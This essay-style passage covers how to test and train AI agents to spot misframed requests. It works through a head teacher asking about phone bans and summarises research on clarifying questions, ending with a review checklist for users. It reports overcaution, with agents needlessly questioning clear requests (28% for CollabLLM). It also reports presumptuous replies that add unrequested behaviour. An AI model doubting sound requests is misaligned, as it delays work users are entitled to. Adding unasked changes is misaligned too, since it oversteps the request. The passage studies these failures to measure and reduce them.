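A test for misframed requests should include cases where the request was right. Otherwise, an agent could get a perfect score by doubting every request. One way to build such a test is to keep the request the same and vary the background. Each version below begins with "Does banning phones raise exam results?"

| Background the agent sees | Best response |
|---|---|
| Parents have written that their children come home upset, and she must reply by Friday | Answer the question and offer to look at bullying |
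| She has already replied to those parents, and the governors want exam figures by Friday | Answer the question; lose marks for suggesting another |
| Parents have written about falling grades, and she must reply by Friday | Answer the question; lose marks for suggesting another |
| None | Answer the question and, at most, ask what led to it |

The second and third versions are controls. They also mention parents and a deadline, so an agent can't pass by reacting to those words alone. People who know schools should first check that the exam figures wouldn't affect the decision in the first version but would be useful in both controls.

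A simulated user would then accept or decline the agent's suggestion, depending on the user's hidden purpose. In every version, the agent would lose marks for changing the question without permission or for raising the suggestion again after the user declined it.

The results should report separately how often the agent catches a misframed request and how often it challenges a good one. Suppose agent A suggests another question for 80% of misframed requests and 60% of good ones, while agent B does so for 60% and 5%. Agent A catches more misframed requests, but if one real request in ten is misframed, only 80 of the 620 suggestions it makes per 1,000 requests (13%) are useful, compared with 60 of agent B's 105 (57%). Nobody knows the true share of misframed requests, so readers need both rates to work out what an agent would do in their own setting.

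Invented cases may still be too neat, and an agent could learn that letters from upset parents always mean bullying. The test would need cases on many subjects, some of them unpublished. Real requests that people later replaced with a different question would be a good source, if used with their consent.

### How grading shapes training

Companies also use grades to train their models. Often, people compare two replies to the same message, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Suppose one reply to the head teacher is a full report on exam results and the other is "What happened that made you look into phones?" A rater who sees only this turn can't see what the question would have led to, so the report looks much more helpful. Zhang, Knox and Choi (*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, 2024) suspect that this is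 why models tend to give complete but presumptuous answers.

One method scores a model's clarifying question by what happens after the user replies. It simulates several users who typed the same words but expect different answers. Each user replies to the question, the model answers, and the score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. If three users expect three different answers, a direct answer can satisfy only one of them and scores at most 1/3, while a good question can score 1. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

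Zhang and colleagues tested this on short factual questions with three small models, and all three did better than when trained on ordinary single-turn ratings. For Llama 3, the score for matching the expected answers rose from 30.9 to 36.5 out of 100. Clearing up ambiguity may not explain the whole gain, because the score on unambiguous questions also rose, from 36.2 to 42.9. The simulated users knew the expected answer when they replied, so they may have given hints, although the team removed replies that contained the answer.

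Those models asked a question every time. The team also trained a version that could choose between asking and answering, and reports that its judgments about when to ask were 3% more accurate than those of existing methods. It was still poor at recognising ambiguity. When judging whether a question was ambiguous, the Llama 2 version agreed with human labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

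*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a reply by simulating several later turns and scoring the conversation on whether the user reached the goal, how much text it took and how engaging a judge model found it. In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also deletes common words, which the user never requested, while the other first asks what the user needs. The code scored higher when each reply was rated for helpfulness on its own, but the question scored higher when the later turns were taken into account.

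In simulated tasks, CollabLLM did 18.5% better on average than the best alternative, though from a low base. For instance, its share of correct maths solutions rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study of 201 people writing documents, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", which is what the head teacher needs. But participants chose from set topics and gave their ratings straight after the conversation, so the study couldn't show whether the documents would have been useful outside it.

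CollabLLM's results also show why a test needs clear questions as controls. On another set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, and GPT-4o on 15%. But CollabLLM also asked needlessly on 28% of the clear ones, and GPT-4o on 4%.

*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of training to deep research. The model asks questions before the research starts, and the researchers report that its questions uncover more of what users want, and lead to better reports, than the clarifying questions built into commercial products. The simulated user holds details that the researchers removed from the request and preferences they inferred from the scoring rubric. A question earns more credit the closer it is in meaning to one of these hidden items, and the agent loses marks if the question isn't close enough to any of them.

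This scoring could discourage the questions most likely to expose a misframed request. "What happened that made you look into phones?" isn't close in meaning to "pupils aged eleven" or "state schools", so the agent might lose marks for asking it. The inferred preferences also come from a rubric written for the original request, so the agent learns to fill in the request's details but not to question its framing. The builders could add misframed requests to the training, but they would also need well-framed ones as controls, or the agent might learn to doubt every request.

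### A review procedure for the person who asked

The head teacher can check her own report without a benchmark or any knowledge of education research. The check takes perhaps ten minutes.

1. **Write the decision in one sentence before opening the report.** Hers might be: "By Friday I have to tell these parents what the school will do about children coming home upset." If she reads the report first, she may write a sentence that fits it.
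2. **State the question the report answered.** She should work this out from the main findings, because the title may only repeat her request. It should include the measure, population, comparison and period: "How much did exam marks at sixteen change in the three years after schools banned phones, compared with similar schools that didn't?" A colleague who hasn't seen the request may do this better, since the colleague can't read her intentions into the report.
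3. **Compare the two sentences.** If no believable answer to the second would change what she does about the first, the report answered the wrong question, however good its sources are.
4. **Check the measures, even if the sentences match.** She should open the two or three sources behind the main conclusion and note what each one measured. A finding about "bullying" might rest on incidents that staff recorded during school hours.
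5. **Accept, extend or rerun.** The table shows when to choose each.

| Choice | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The findings help with the decision, or show after a proper search that nobody knows the answer | A report on bullying that covers evenings and pupils of the right age |
| Extend | The question is right, but a measure, group or alternative is missing | A report on bullying that covers only school hours |
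| Rerun | No believable finding would change the decision | The report on exam results |

To extend a report, she can continue the same conversation and name what is missing. To rerun it, she should start a new conversation, because the earlier work could steer the agent back towards exams. The new request should begin with the decision:

> I have to reply by Friday to parents whose children are coming home upset. Some of the bullying may involve phones. What have schools done that reduced bullying or distress among pupils aged eleven to thirteen, including in the evenings? If another question would help me more, tell me, but answer this one too.

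She should check the new report in the same way, since her second question could also be wrong.
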